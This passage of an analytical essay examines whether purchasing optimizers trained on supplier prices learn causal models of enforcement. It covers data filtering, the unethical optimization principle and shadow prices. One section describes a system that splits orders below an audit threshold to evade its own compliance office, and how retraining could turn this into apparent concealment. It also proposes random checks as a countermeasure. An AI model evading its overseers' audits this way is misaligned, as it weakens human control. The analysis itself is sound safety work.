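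The result extends to whole networks of causes, including some the agent never observes, but its assumptions are demanding. The agent must perform well under interventions on every variable in the environment and under random mixtures of those interventions. Some change in the environment must alter the best decision, and the agent's decision must not affect the conditions that determine how well it does. The theorem also excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments, such as one where a cause changes how much the outcome varies but not its average.

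The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place. This doesn't weaken the conclusion, because coping with an unknown intervention is at least as hard.

A system tested on ordinary price data may not encounter these conditions. Developers often train a system on some of the quotes and test it on the rest, which come from the same regions and years, so it can score very well without being tested on any intervention.

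The system may also be unable to learn a causal model from its data. Suppose regions with more inspector visits also have more expensive castings. The visits may raise the prices, or prosperous foundries may pay more tax, which funds more inspectors. Both explanations can fit the same records, but they imply different results when a government sends extra inspectors to C. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, however much its training rewards it for coping with change. Their theorem implies that a system has a causal model if it copes with enough kinds of crackdown, but it doesn't imply that any particular system will cope.

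A large buyer would also violate the assumption about influence, for example if its orders earned C enough money to install better filters. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have extended the theorem to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

The recovered model covers only the causes of what the agent is trying to achieve. A buyer that minimizes cost has to learn how inspections affect C's price, but not that C's fumes make the neighbours ill, unless the illness also affects the price, perhaps through lawsuits. So the buyer could have an excellent model of why C is cheap and no representation of the harm.

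### Many goals, or only the next order

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that pursue many goals in an environment whose rules stay fixed. Each goal can involve several steps. Suppose an agent's chance of achieving any goal of up to $n$ steps is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then its choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

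$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is one half and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps. The estimate comes from a series of either-or choices. For example, we could ask an agent to bet on whether C's quote will rise after more than $k$ of the next 50 inspections. The value of $k$ at which the agent changes its bet shows roughly how likely it thinks a rise is.

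Richens and colleagues tested this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

They also proved that an agent which pursues only immediate outcomes does not need such a model. Even if it always makes the best choice, nobody can recover the transition probabilities from its choices. Similarly, a buyer that takes the lowest quote each morning can choose perfectly today without being able to predict tomorrow's quotes.

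An agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with a new environment than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. If two things always change together, the agent may achieve every goal without knowing which causes the other. A purchasing system that handled many kinds of order could therefore still fail when a government changed the rules.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, but a buyer can't see enforcement directly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that choose at random.

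*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a result closer to the problem of B and C. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets with high confidence, an agent that does well on those bets must remember the histories differently. Suppose B and C both quote 104 today, their past quotes differ, and inspections have just begun. The buyer bets on whether each quote will still be below 108 in April, and the chance is 90% for B and 10% for C. A buyer that remembers how their past quotes differed can win 90% of its bets, while one that stored only "104" for both must treat them alike and wins 50% on average.

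However, if only 1% of the decisions used to judge the buyer are bets like this, failing to distinguish B from C lowers its overall success rate by just 0.4 percentage points. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test.

Richens and colleagues also note that their theorem proves an agent's choices contain a model of the environment, but not that the agent uses that model to plan.

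### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Experiments with simulated planets show that a system can predict accurately without modelling the cause. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a network with 109 million weights learned to predict planets' positions from ten million simulated sequences. Its $R^2$ on new solar systems was above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further on a few examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and it did poorly.

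They also retrained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best summarized its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and falls with the square of the distance. The search found a different formula in each of five samples, and three of the formulas didn't include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

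The same researchers studied models trained on records of the board game Othello. Most of the moves these models predicted were legal. But when the researchers retrained them on small new tasks, the models tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A purchasing system could make the same mistake with B and C, whose next quotes are usually the same for different reasons.

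Other evidence from Othello is more favourable. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues altered a model's internal record of the board. The model's predicted moves changed to match, even for boards unlike any in its training data. A model can apparently use an internal board to predict moves and still make little use of it when learning something new.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that design choices explain much of the failure with orbits. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a probe recovered the coordinates from the network's representation of the bins with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network couldn't reliably calculate distances or the gravitational forces that depend on them.

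Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to past positions during training so the network would learn to tolerate its own small errors. These changes improved its predictions, but its representations also depended on how much of the past it received as input.

| Past positions visible | $R^2$ for gravitational force | $R^2$ for the shape of the orbit |
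|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to past positions and continue the curve, as the astronomer Kepler did, but with only two positions it represents the force.

So the earlier failure was not a fixed limit of transformers. But Liu and colleagues chose to show the network two positions because they already knew Newton's law, under which the present position and the one before it are enough to predict the next. The network that saw 100 positions made better predictions, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen that network, which had learned ellipses. The evidence for a Newtonian model comes from linear probes, which don't establish that the network uses the force or could apply it to a new task.

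A system trained on prices might likewise do well by extending each region's price curve, until a crackdown pushes prices off it. Giving the system a shorter price history probably wouldn't help the way it did with planets, because an inspection campaign can last for months and two consecutive quotes of 104 are very little evidence of whether one is under way.

### Telling the two apart

To test whether the system models the failure behind a low price or only exploits the price, we can change the conditions and compare its forecasts. We need to know where and when inspections happened, even though the system receives only unlabelled numbers.

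B and C make a good test because they charge the same price for different reasons. The researcher gives the system both foundries' histories, then changes one condition at a time. The table shows what a system that has modelled both causes should predict.

| Change | B's next quote | C's next quote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 104 |
| Monthly inspections begin | 104 | 112 |
| Drought ends the cheap hydropower | 112 | 104 |
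| Both | 112 | 112 |

A system that has learned only that foundries B and C are cheap will give them the same forecast in every row. The histories must contain some clue that the two differ, such as higher quotes from B in past dry years. Otherwise no system could pass, and a failure would not show that a system had learned only the low prices.

A simulated crackdown can also test whether the system's forecasts level off. In the earlier example, the price rose by 0.8 for each percentage point of detection but stopped rising at 112, when every foundry complied. A system that continued the straight line would forecast 132 at a detection rate of 40%. The researcher should leave high detection rates out of the training data, so that the system can't reproduce a memorised answer. Foundry A is a useful control, because it already complies and its quote shouldn't change. Real crackdowns usually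 change other things too, so a system that would forecast a real one accurately may still fail a simulation that alters only one column.

Testing the system on a new country can show whether it has learned something general. It could train on thirty countries and then receive a few months of price quotes from another. If it tracks enforcement, it should be able to estimate how strict the new country is from the pattern of prices across goods, and forecast the effect of an inspection campaign there, whereas a system that has only stored one number for each country will have to start again. Failure is hard to interpret, because officials in the new country might take bribes instead of imposing fines, which would change how inspections affect prices.

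The researcher could also let the system request a limited number of quotes from foundries whose prices it hasn't seen. If it keeps choosing regions with few inspections, even among regions the researcher has matched for power costs and wages, it is searching for more suppliers like C.

In the remaining test, the researcher trains a probe to find the number inside the system that best tracks inspection rates, then changes that number from "lax" to "strict" while leaving the input unchanged. If the system uses the number to represent enforcement, its forecast for C should rise and its forecast for B should stay the same. Li and colleagues did something similar with Othello.

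Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test risks circular reasoning. Researchers who use it expect the system to adapt sensibly when someone alters its internal state, which comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. I think the warning matters less if the researchers treat sensible adaptation as the result to measure, since a system without a causal model could then fail the test.

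If a system passes, the researcher could follow the orbit study and retrain it on a few examples of something else that depends on enforcement, such as how many filter cartridges each foundry buys. A system that uses its representation of enforcement should then predict that B buys cartridges and C doesn't, although both charge 104.

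## Whether this knowledge would make a restricted system dangerous

A system that passed those tests would have learned something about enforcement, perhaps against its developers' wishes. Whether that makes it more dangerous depends on an argument with four premises:

1. A restricted system is safer partly because it doesn't know how institutions work.
2. Prices carry some of that knowledge.
3. Training on prices extracts it.
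4. What the system extracts helps it to cause harm or avoid correction.

If all four are true, a developer who trains a system on prices gets less safety than the restriction seems to offer.

### Inspectors and reviewers

Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument concerns a system's ignorance of the people who check its work. Foundry inspectors abroad don't check a purchasing system's work, and knowing that they rarely visit foundry C wouldn't help the system produce a plan that appeals to its reviewers. The audit argument would therefore still hold even if the system knew a lot about fume enforcement.

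But a system's own overseers can also affect the prices it sees. Suppose the buyer's compliance office, which oversees the system, audits the supplier on any order above 1,000 castings, and suppliers add 2 per casting to such orders to cover the paperwork. The system's data then contain a jump in price at 1,000 castings that its own overseers caused. So a system's ignorance of an institution matters for safety mostly when that institution oversees the system or its owner.

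It is well established that prices carry some information about enforcement, but they usually reflect lawful causes too. Even if a signal that can't separate wage theft from low legal wages doesn't count as knowledge of an institution, a system that only has to find cheap labour can still use it, because both causes lower the quote. The system needs to separate them only to predict what a crackdown would do.

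### What filtering keeps out

Whether training extracts the information depends on how widely enforcement affects prices and how often enforcement changes. Developers might hope to prevent this by filtering the training data, as they do with dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 papers on sensitive biology. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions they had to answer without seeing a list of choices. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid safeguards the researchers had added after training.

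The filtered models still did well on a test of 1,000 questions if the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Information about enforcement is spread thinly over thousands of ordinary price quotes, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

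Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments about medicine instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. But filtering became much less effective when they deliberately mislabelled a few more words, though they could partly compensate by removing more text.

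Rathi and Radford also recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. They warn that influential data could pass a filter because it looks nothing like the forbidden subject. The price of a pair of gloves is an extreme case of such data. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), filtering fails when developers can identify only half of the harmful examples. Developers could identify hardly any of the harmful examples among supplier quotes.

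The closest thing to a test of a cost-trained system is a study of protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences and read no ordinary text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Larger models are normally better at predicting the effects of mutations. Without viral proteins in training, increasing model size produced only 36% of the usual improvement for viruses, but 99% of it for other organisms.

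Filtering out some viral families had little effect on the others, so the models apparently needed data from a family to do well on it. This is some evidence that a system won't reconstruct what its data leave out, but other results in the study are less encouraging. Training the filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained. Anyone with the missing sequences could restore the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time.

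*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) made removed knowledge harder to restore by alternating ordinary training with steps designed to make the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with 1 billion parameters, regaining the knowledge then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

All these methods need a way to identify the unwanted material. Maiwald and colleagues could use a public database that lists the organism each protein comes from, but nobody has a comparable list of which quotes are low because of a breach. Developers can therefore keep statutes and inspectors' reports out of a system fairly reliably, but not the effect of enforcement on prices.

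### Relying on weak oversight without describing it

The argument is weakest where it moves from this knowledge to harm. A system might learn that castings are cheap wherever an unlabelled column of numbers is close to zero, but that is very far from knowing which official is absent. To bribe an inspector, it would have to know that inspectors exist, that they can be bribed and who covers the foundry. To deceive one, it would need some idea of what the inspector believes. A table of prices contains none of this information, and training only on numbers doesn't give a system a language to lie in.

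However, a plan can rely on weak oversight without describing it. For example, the compliance office audits orders above 1,000 castings. A system that needs 3,000 castings can cut its costs by 6,000 by placing four orders of 750, and the office will audit none of them. The system only has to represent a jump in a price curve to get the same result as if it had set out to avoid the auditors.

The system could treat inspectors abroad the same way, moving its orders whenever the numbers in the visits column rise and prices are about to go up. A region that started enforcing its rules would soon lose business to regions that didn't. If enough buyers used such systems, officials elsewhere might notice and decide to inspect less.

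Ignorance still limits what the system can do. It can avoid only the checks that affect the numbers it sees, so an audit that costs suppliers nothing would cause no jump in price from which it could learn to avoid the audit. Nothing in its training would lead it to hide its behaviour either. Anyone who opens the order book will find four orders of 750 on the same day, whereas a system with information about auditors might have spread them over a month.

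That protection may not last if the developers keep retraining the system. Suppose the office responds by adding up all orders placed on the same day, and suppliers adjust their prices accordingly. A system retrained on the new prices would learn to spread its orders over several days. Each correction would change the prices the system learns from, so after repeated corrections its behaviour would look like concealment. To avoid this, an overseer can check orders at random and keep the cost of the checks out of the system's data.

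Price data could help a system exploit weak oversight, and evade some of the oversight applied to the system itself, but they help it very little with deliberate deception. The danger would be greater if somebody connected the system to a language model, which could supply the words it lacks. But that language model would already know about inspectors and how people deceive them, so the restriction would have failed whatever the prices contained.

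### The cheapest of fifty suppliers

A purchasing system can do a lot of harm without any knowledge of institutions. Suppose 50 suppliers offer the same casting, each at its own cost. The 45 compliant suppliers have an average cost of 100, and the five violators have an average cost of 92 because they don't spend money on compliance. Costs in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 and are independent across suppliers. The system sorts the quotes and buys from the cheapest supplier.

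To find the probability that the cheapest supplier is a violator, take each possible cost $x$. One of the five violators must have that cost, while the other four violators and all 45 compliant suppliers have higher ones. Adding up over all values of $x$ gives

$$P = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 5\, f(x)\,[1 - F(x)]^{4}\,[1 - G(x)]^{45}\,dx \approx 0.75,$$

where $f$ is the probability density of a violator's cost, $F(x)$ is the chance that a violator's cost is below $x$, and $G(x)$ is the same chance for a compliant supplier. A supplier picked at random has a 10% chance of being a violator, but the cheapest has a 75% chance. The system needs no training to do this, since sorting a list is enough.

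Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020), in *An unethical optimization principle*, gave the general result. They consider an AI system that picks the strategy with the highest apparent return, unaware that some strategies carry a risk of fines, boycotts or other penalties. They call these strategies unethical, and show that under mild conditions the system is disproportionately likely to choose one. They measure the effect by an odds ratio,

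$$\Upsilon = \frac{p_U}{1-p_U} \div \frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the share of strategies that are unethical and $p_U$ is the probability that the system picks one. In the supplier example, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\Upsilon$ is about 27.5.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change | Chance that the cheapest supplier is a violator |
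|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 500 suppliers, of which 50 are violators | 93% |
| Violators average 96 instead of 92 | 38% |
| All five violators have the same cost, which varies as before | 29% |

The rise to 93% illustrates the most worrying part of the principle, which is that a better search is more likely to pick an unethical strategy. If returns are normally distributed and unethical strategies have any advantage on average, the chance of picking one approaches certainty as the number of strategies grows.

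This doesn't hold if extreme returns are common enough, that is, if the distribution is fat-tailed. The odds ratio then approaches $(1+\gamma)^\nu$, where $\gamma$ is the extra spread of unethical returns and $\nu$ is smaller when extremes are more common. If violators are cheaper on average but no more variable, $\gamma$ is zero and the ratio approaches 1, because a few suppliers with extremely low costs win almost every order, and they are no more likely than other suppliers to be violators.

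However, costs can't fall without limit, because iron and electricity cost money. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (2019 preprint) also covers returns with a fixed limit. If the whole distribution of returns, including the limit, is shifted in violators' favour, a large enough search will again almost always pick a violator.

The last row of the table drops the assumption that costs are independent. Violators in one region may share the same wages and power prices, so the five together can be no more likely than one to produce a very low quote. Beale and colleagues acknowledge that similar strategies often have similar returns, but their main formulas don't account for this.

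Their definitions also fit weak enforcement poorly. In their model, unethical strategies look better because the system overlooks the expected penalty. If nobody will ever punish a foundry for its fumes, there is no penalty to overlook, and the model would class the foundry as ethical. The violators' advantage of 8 in the supplier example comes from the compliance cost they avoid. The mathematics of picking the best of many options is the same for either source of advantage, but the principle's definition is narrower than its name suggests.

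Keeping the system ignorant doesn't reduce the 75%. It may also rule out a remedy, because a system with no concept of labour law can't follow an instruction to respect it. Beale and colleagues suggest inspecting the top-ranked options by hand, since unethical options are concentrated there. In the original example, visiting the ten cheapest suppliers would typically find three or four of the five violators.

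### Hiding prices, places or differences

A developer worried about either kind of harm could, for example, replace the prices in the data with physical quantities, such as the iron, electricity and hours of work in each casting. This hides wages, tariffs, subsidies and fines, but it may expose the breach more clearly, because fume filters use electricity and foundry C leaves its filters off. A system told to minimize electricity would then prefer C to A because of the breach. The system would also be much less useful, as the example of the titanium brackets showed.

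Removing suppliers' locations would hide which region each quote came from, but freight charges could reveal it. In *Connecting the Dots*, models trained on distances from a hidden city predicted its distance to other faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometres. A purchasing system might similarly work out a supplier's location from three or four freight charges to known ports. It could also group suppliers whose freight charges and prices move together, without naming the place. Removing locations would also make the system worse at allowing for delivery times, tariffs or a closed port.

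Averaging prices across regions removes more information. If the system is given one price for castings from A, B and C, it can't favour C, but it can't favour B either, so a foundry no longer gets orders for having cheap hydropower. Averaging also doesn't entirely remove the effect of weak enforcement. If most castings come from lax regions, their average price will still be too low, and the system will design machines with more castings.

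The example of the 50 suppliers gives a rough idea of what averaging costs the buyer.

| How the buyer chooses | Chance of a violator | Average cost per casting |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest of all 50 | 75% | 85.6 |
| At random, because all prices look the same | 10% | 99.2 |
| Cheapest of the 45 compliant suppliers | 0% | 89.0 |

Hiding the differences raises the buyer's cost by 13.6 and still leaves a 10% chance of choosing a violator. Excluding the violators would raise it by only 3.4, but someone would first have to identify them. The increase is smaller because most of the saving from a wide search comes from lawful differences between suppliers. Correcting the prices instead of hiding them could also preserve those differences.

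## Shadow prices as corrections to market prices

Correcting a market price requires deciding how much to add or subtract. Economists call the corrected figure a shadow price. The term is easier to define in mathematical optimization, where it means the change in the best achievable result from loosening a constraint by one unit.

### A cap and its shadow price

Suppose a foundry has to make one batch of castings and can split it between two processes. Process A costs 100 per batch and emits 2 tonnes of pollution, while process B costs 130 and emits 0.5 tonnes. With no rule on emissions, the foundry uses only A. Then the government caps emissions at 1 tonne. If the foundry makes a share $a$ of the batch with A, it emits

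$$2a + 0.5(1-a) = 0.5 + 1.5a$$

tonnes, so $a$ can be at most one third. The cheapest lawful batch is one third A and two thirds B, and it costs 120.

If the government raised the cap to 2 tonnes, the foundry could go back to using only A and pay 100. The extra tonne would save it 20, and half a tonne would save it 10, so the shadow price of the cap is 20 per tonne. The shadow price is the same for any cap between 0.5 and 2 tonnes. Above 2 tonnes, raising the cap further saves nothing, so the shadow price is zero. Below 0.5 tonnes, no mix of the two processes meets the cap.

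The same number comes from replacing the cap with a charge of $\lambda$ per tonne. The foundry will only be willing to use both processes if they cost the same, which requires

$$100 + 2\lambda = 130 + 0.5\lambda, \qquad \text{so } \lambda = 20.$$

Mathematicians call $\lambda$ the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. It measures how much the foundry would save if the cap allowed one more tonne of pollution, not how much that tonne would harm the neighbours. The harm might be worth 5 or 500, and the shadow price would still be 20. The shadow price matches the harm only if the government has set the cap at the point where the harm from one more tonne equals the foundry's saving.

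### Why the right charge isn't enough

With a charge of 20 per tonne, A and B both cost 140, and so does every mix of the two. An optimizer therefore has no reason to choose one third A, and could just as well use only A and emit 2 tonnes. If the charge is 19, A costs 138 and B costs 139.5, so the foundry uses only A. If it is 21, the foundry uses only B and spends 10 more on production than it needs to meet the cap. No fixed charge makes the foundry choose the right mix, so somebody still has to impose the cap.

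A government could adjust the charge after every batch, raising it by 3 for each tonne above the cap and lowering it by 3 for each tonne below. Starting from zero, the charge climbs to 21, and the foundry switches to B. The charge then drops to 19.5, and the foundry goes back to A. From then on, the charge repeats the cycle 19.5, 22.5, 21, and the foundry makes one batch with A for every two with B. Its emissions average 1 tonne per batch and its production cost averages 120, the same as under the cap. But if the government stopped measuring emissions and froze the charge, the foundry would use only one process.

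Developers of AI systems often handle limits in this way, raising the multiplier when the system breaches a limit and lowering it otherwise, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. They face the same difficulty as the government. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patrolling agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another region. The paper shows that no fixed weighting of the three rewards guarantees this behaviour. A developer also cannot adjust the weights for a while, stop, and rely on the policy the agent has at that moment. The paper instead proposes training the agent to act on the current values of the multipliers, and continuing to adjust them while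 it operates.

Fixed penalties also did badly in an experiment in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025), where a network had to meet a constraint set at 70%. None of the penalties hit that target, even though they spanned a millionfold range. The network was 74% accurate with the penalty that came closest to the target, and 84% accurate with an adjustable multiplier.

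Adjustment fails if nothing can satisfy the limit. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The multiplier kept growing until it ruined the agent's training, though rescaling the multipliers prevented this. With a cap of 0.4 tonnes, the foundry's charge would likewise rise forever.

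### Accounting prices for public projects

The second kind of shadow price comes from governments deciding whether to build projects such as steelworks and irrigation canals, where market prices can mislead them. For example, a tariff can raise the price of steel above what it costs the country, and a project that loses money at market prices may still make the country better off. In the late 1960s and 1970s, economists worked out "accounting prices" for planners to use instead. Little and Mirrlees published one of the best-known methods in 1974 and summarized it in *Project Appraisal and Planning Twenty Years On* (1990).

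Drèze and Stern (1987), in *The Theory of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, define the shadow price of a good as the total effect on social welfare of one more unit supplied by the public sector. A small project is then worth doing if it makes a profit at shadow prices. Under certain conditions, these prices are also the Lagrange multipliers in a problem where the planner maximizes welfare, instead of minimizing cost, without using more of any good than is available. Once the planner announces the prices, each public enterprise can use its own detailed knowledge to choose projects, much as Hayek's tin users did with market prices.

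Calculating shadow prices requires a model that predicts what a project will change, and a judgement about which changes count as improvements. Drèze and Stern stress that the prices can also depend heavily on government policy. If a project uses more steel, for example, the effect on welfare depends on whether the government allows more imports or leaves other users with less.

The usual rule is to value traded goods at their world price. Suppose steel costs 100 a tonne abroad and 130 at home because of a tariff. If a public project uses one more tonne and the country imports it, the country pays foreigners 100. The other 30 moves from the project to the treasury, so the accounting price is 100. Little and Mirrlees say that their rules would reject a project to make cars if it used more foreign exchange than importing them would. Dasgupta and Stiglitz, in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Trade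 Policies*, found that the rule holds even if the tariffs are badly chosen, but not if there is an import quota or the government faces a budget constraint.

This rule wouldn't correct the price of foundry C's castings. If C is abroad and quotes 104 because nobody inspects it, the buyer's country pays 104, so that is the accounting price. The rule removes distortions caused by the country's own tariffs, but not the effects of foreign governments' failures on the world price. A planner could add the harm to C's neighbours, but only by deciding that the welfare of people in another country counts.

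### Deriving a shadow wage and a shadow exchange rate

A shadow wage measures what society gives up when a project hires a worker. Suppose a public project pays 10 a day and hires somebody from a crowded family farm, where one more worker adds only 4 a day to the harvest. The country loses 4 of output, and the family gains 6 of income. In Drèze and Stern's version of the Little-Mirrlees formula, with the farm's output valued at its market price, the shadow wage is

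$$4 - b\,(10 - 4),$$

where $b$ is the net social value of giving the family one more unit of income. If $b$ is zero, the shadow wage is 4. If the planner thinks the government would have put the money to better use, $b$ is negative, and a value of −0.5 gives a shadow wage of 7. If the planner is keen to help poor families and sets $b$ at 0.5, the shadow wage falls to 1. Little and Mirrlees generally presumed that public income was more valuable, which brings the shadow wage closer to the market wage.

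The starting point for a shadow wage depends on the labour market. It is the lowest wage the worker would accept if they would otherwise have been unemployed, or the value of what they would have produced for another employer if labour is fully employed.

All of these can be well below the legal wage, so a shadow wage is a poor remedy for wage theft. It measures what the economy loses when somebody changes jobs, rather than what an employer owes. An optimizer that used a wage of 4 instead of 10 would choose methods that need more labour, and its calculation would not show whether the workers were paid.

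The shadow exchange rate corrects the value of foreign currency in a country that restricts imports. Suppose the country gets another 100 dollars, and its licensing office lets importers spend 60 on machinery, with a 10% tariff, and 40 on cars, with a 50% tariff. At home the machinery sells for the equivalent of 66 dollars and the cars for 60, 126 in total. Foreign exchange is therefore worth 26% more than its value at the official rate. If that rate is 10 pesos to the dollar, the shadow rate is 12.6. The premium is an average of the two tariffs, weighted by how importers spend the extra money. Drèze and Stern derive this formula assuming that world prices are fixed and that relative prices within the group of imports are right.

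Planners used these methods, but not for long. According to Little and Mirrlees, the World Bank had fairly full sets of conversion factors and shadow wages for nearly twenty countries, and its use of shadow prices peaked around 1981. By 1990 it apparently relied on a single conversion factor for most goods that countries don't trade. Little and Mirrlees partly blame incentives. The bank was under pressure to lend, analysts who reported honestly on bad projects didn't get promoted, and forecasts of projects' returns became increasingly optimistic without justification. A purchasing department that corrected its own input prices might face similar pressure, since every upward correction makes a cheap supplier look worse.

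### When an error in the charge does more harm than an error in the limit

A regulator never knows exactly what it costs firms to cut pollution, so both a charge and a limit will usually be set somewhat wrong. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which error does more harm.

Suppose a regulator expects 10 tonnes to be the best cut in pollution, because at that point cutting another tonne would cost 20 and bring 20 of benefit. It can charge firms 20 per tonne emitted or order them to cut 10 tonnes. If cutting turns out to cost 6 per tonne more than expected, the loss from this error depends on how fast the cost of cutting another tonne rises as firms cut more, and how fast the benefit falls.

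| Rise in cost, per tonne | Fall in benefit, per tonne | Best cut | Cut under the charge | Cut under the limit | Loss from the charge | Loss from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 6 |

In the first row, firms facing the charge cut one tonne too few, while the limit forces them to cut two tonnes too many. In the second, costs rise slowly with each tonne cut, so the cost of another tonne falls back to 20 only when firms cut much less. They stop at 4 tonnes, even though each further tonne would still have brought a large benefit.

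Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of the charge is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''^2}\,(C'' + B''),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of the cost of another tonne. $C''$ is the slope of that cost, and $B''$ is the slope of the benefit, which is negative. An error of 6 makes $\sigma^2$ equal to 36, and the formula gives 4.5 for the first row and −18 for the second, which are the differences between the losses in the table. The limit is better whenever the benefit changes faster than the cost.

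The foundry with processes A and B is an extreme case because each tonne it cuts costs 20, however many it has already cut, so $C''$ is zero. If the charge is 1 too low, the foundry emits 2 tonnes, and if it is 1 too high, the foundry emits 0.5. An error of a tenth of a tonne in a cap changes emissions by only that amount. Optimizers that choose from a short list of suppliers or processes will often face flat marginal costs like these, which is a reason to give them limits as well as corrected prices.

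Charges work better than limits when each tonne of pollution does about the same harm, regardless of the total. The regulator can charge firms for that harm and let them find the right amount. Charges also work better when many firms have unrelated costs, because each firm can cut as much as is worthwhile for it. A limit works better near a threshold, such as the amount of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming.

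Weitzman mentions that some pollution, such as what seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, is nearly impossible to measure, which makes a charge per tonne useless. It is fairly easy to check whether the mine has installed the required equipment, and this difference matters where enforcement is weak.

### Forbidding instead of charging

Some people object that certain breaches shouldn't have a price at all. Allowing a buyer to use forced labour by paying a large enough charge would mean treating the workers' freedom as something for sale.

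Sandel (2013), in *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning*, gives two reasons for keeping some things off the market. One is fairness, since a desperately poor person who sells a kidney may not have had much choice. The other is that putting a price on something can corrupt it. He thinks a market in children, for example, would erode the norm of unconditional parental love. According to a critical review published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, he also distinguishes a fine, which expresses moral disapproval, from a fee, which doesn't. Becker's foundry leaves its filters off because the expected penalty is only 4, so it is treating the fine as a fee.

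Lawyers make a similar distinction. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, describe a "liability rule" as one that lets someone take or destroy what another person is entitled to if they pay a value set by the state. They think such rules often suit pollution, where a factory can't negotiate with ten thousand neighbours and nobody is sure who could avoid the harm most cheaply. Other entitlements are inalienable, so the law forbids their sale even between willing parties. One of their examples is selling oneself into slavery, which is forbidden partly because there is no acceptable way to put a figure on the distress it causes other people.

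Forced labour is closer to theft than to a sale, because the worker never agreed. Calabresi and Melamed argue that if the law charged a thief only the value of what he took, anyone could take anything at the official price, without the owner's consent. The law therefore has to add an extra amount, which they call an "undefinable kicker", so that the penalty doesn't work as a price.

An economist can reply that a ban also has a shadow price. Suppose a foundry that uses forced labour quotes 90 for a casting, and the cheapest lawful foundry quotes 104. The ban is a constraint that sets the number of castings bought from the first foundry to zero. Breaking the ban for one casting would save the buyer 14, so its shadow price is 14 per casting. Unlike with a charge, the buyer isn't allowed to pay this amount and use the first foundry anyway.

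A charge of 15 would also keep a cost-minimizing buyer away, but only until the foundry cut its quote to 88, whereas the ban would still apply at that price. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) describes the same problem in AI systems, where a penalty may not stop the system from choosing forbidden actions if the multiplier is too small.

The 14 is still useful because it measures buyers' temptation to break the ban. If they care only about money, they will obey it only where the expected penalty is above 14 per casting. But the 14 doesn't measure the wrong done to the workers. If the foundry's quote rose to 104, the shadow price of the ban would fall to zero, though the case for the ban would be as strong as before.

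I think the reply shows that an optimizer can follow a prohibition, but it doesn't answer the moral objection. The mathematics handles a cap on fumes and a ban on forced labour in the same way, so people can't use it to decide which harms to charge for and which to forbid. Once they have decided, a ban is simpler to give a purchasing system, because somebody can delete the forbidden suppliers from the list before the search begins, without estimating the harm in money. That person still has to know which suppliers use forced labour, and can't learn this from the quotes.

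## True-cost accounting as a filter on what an optimizer sees

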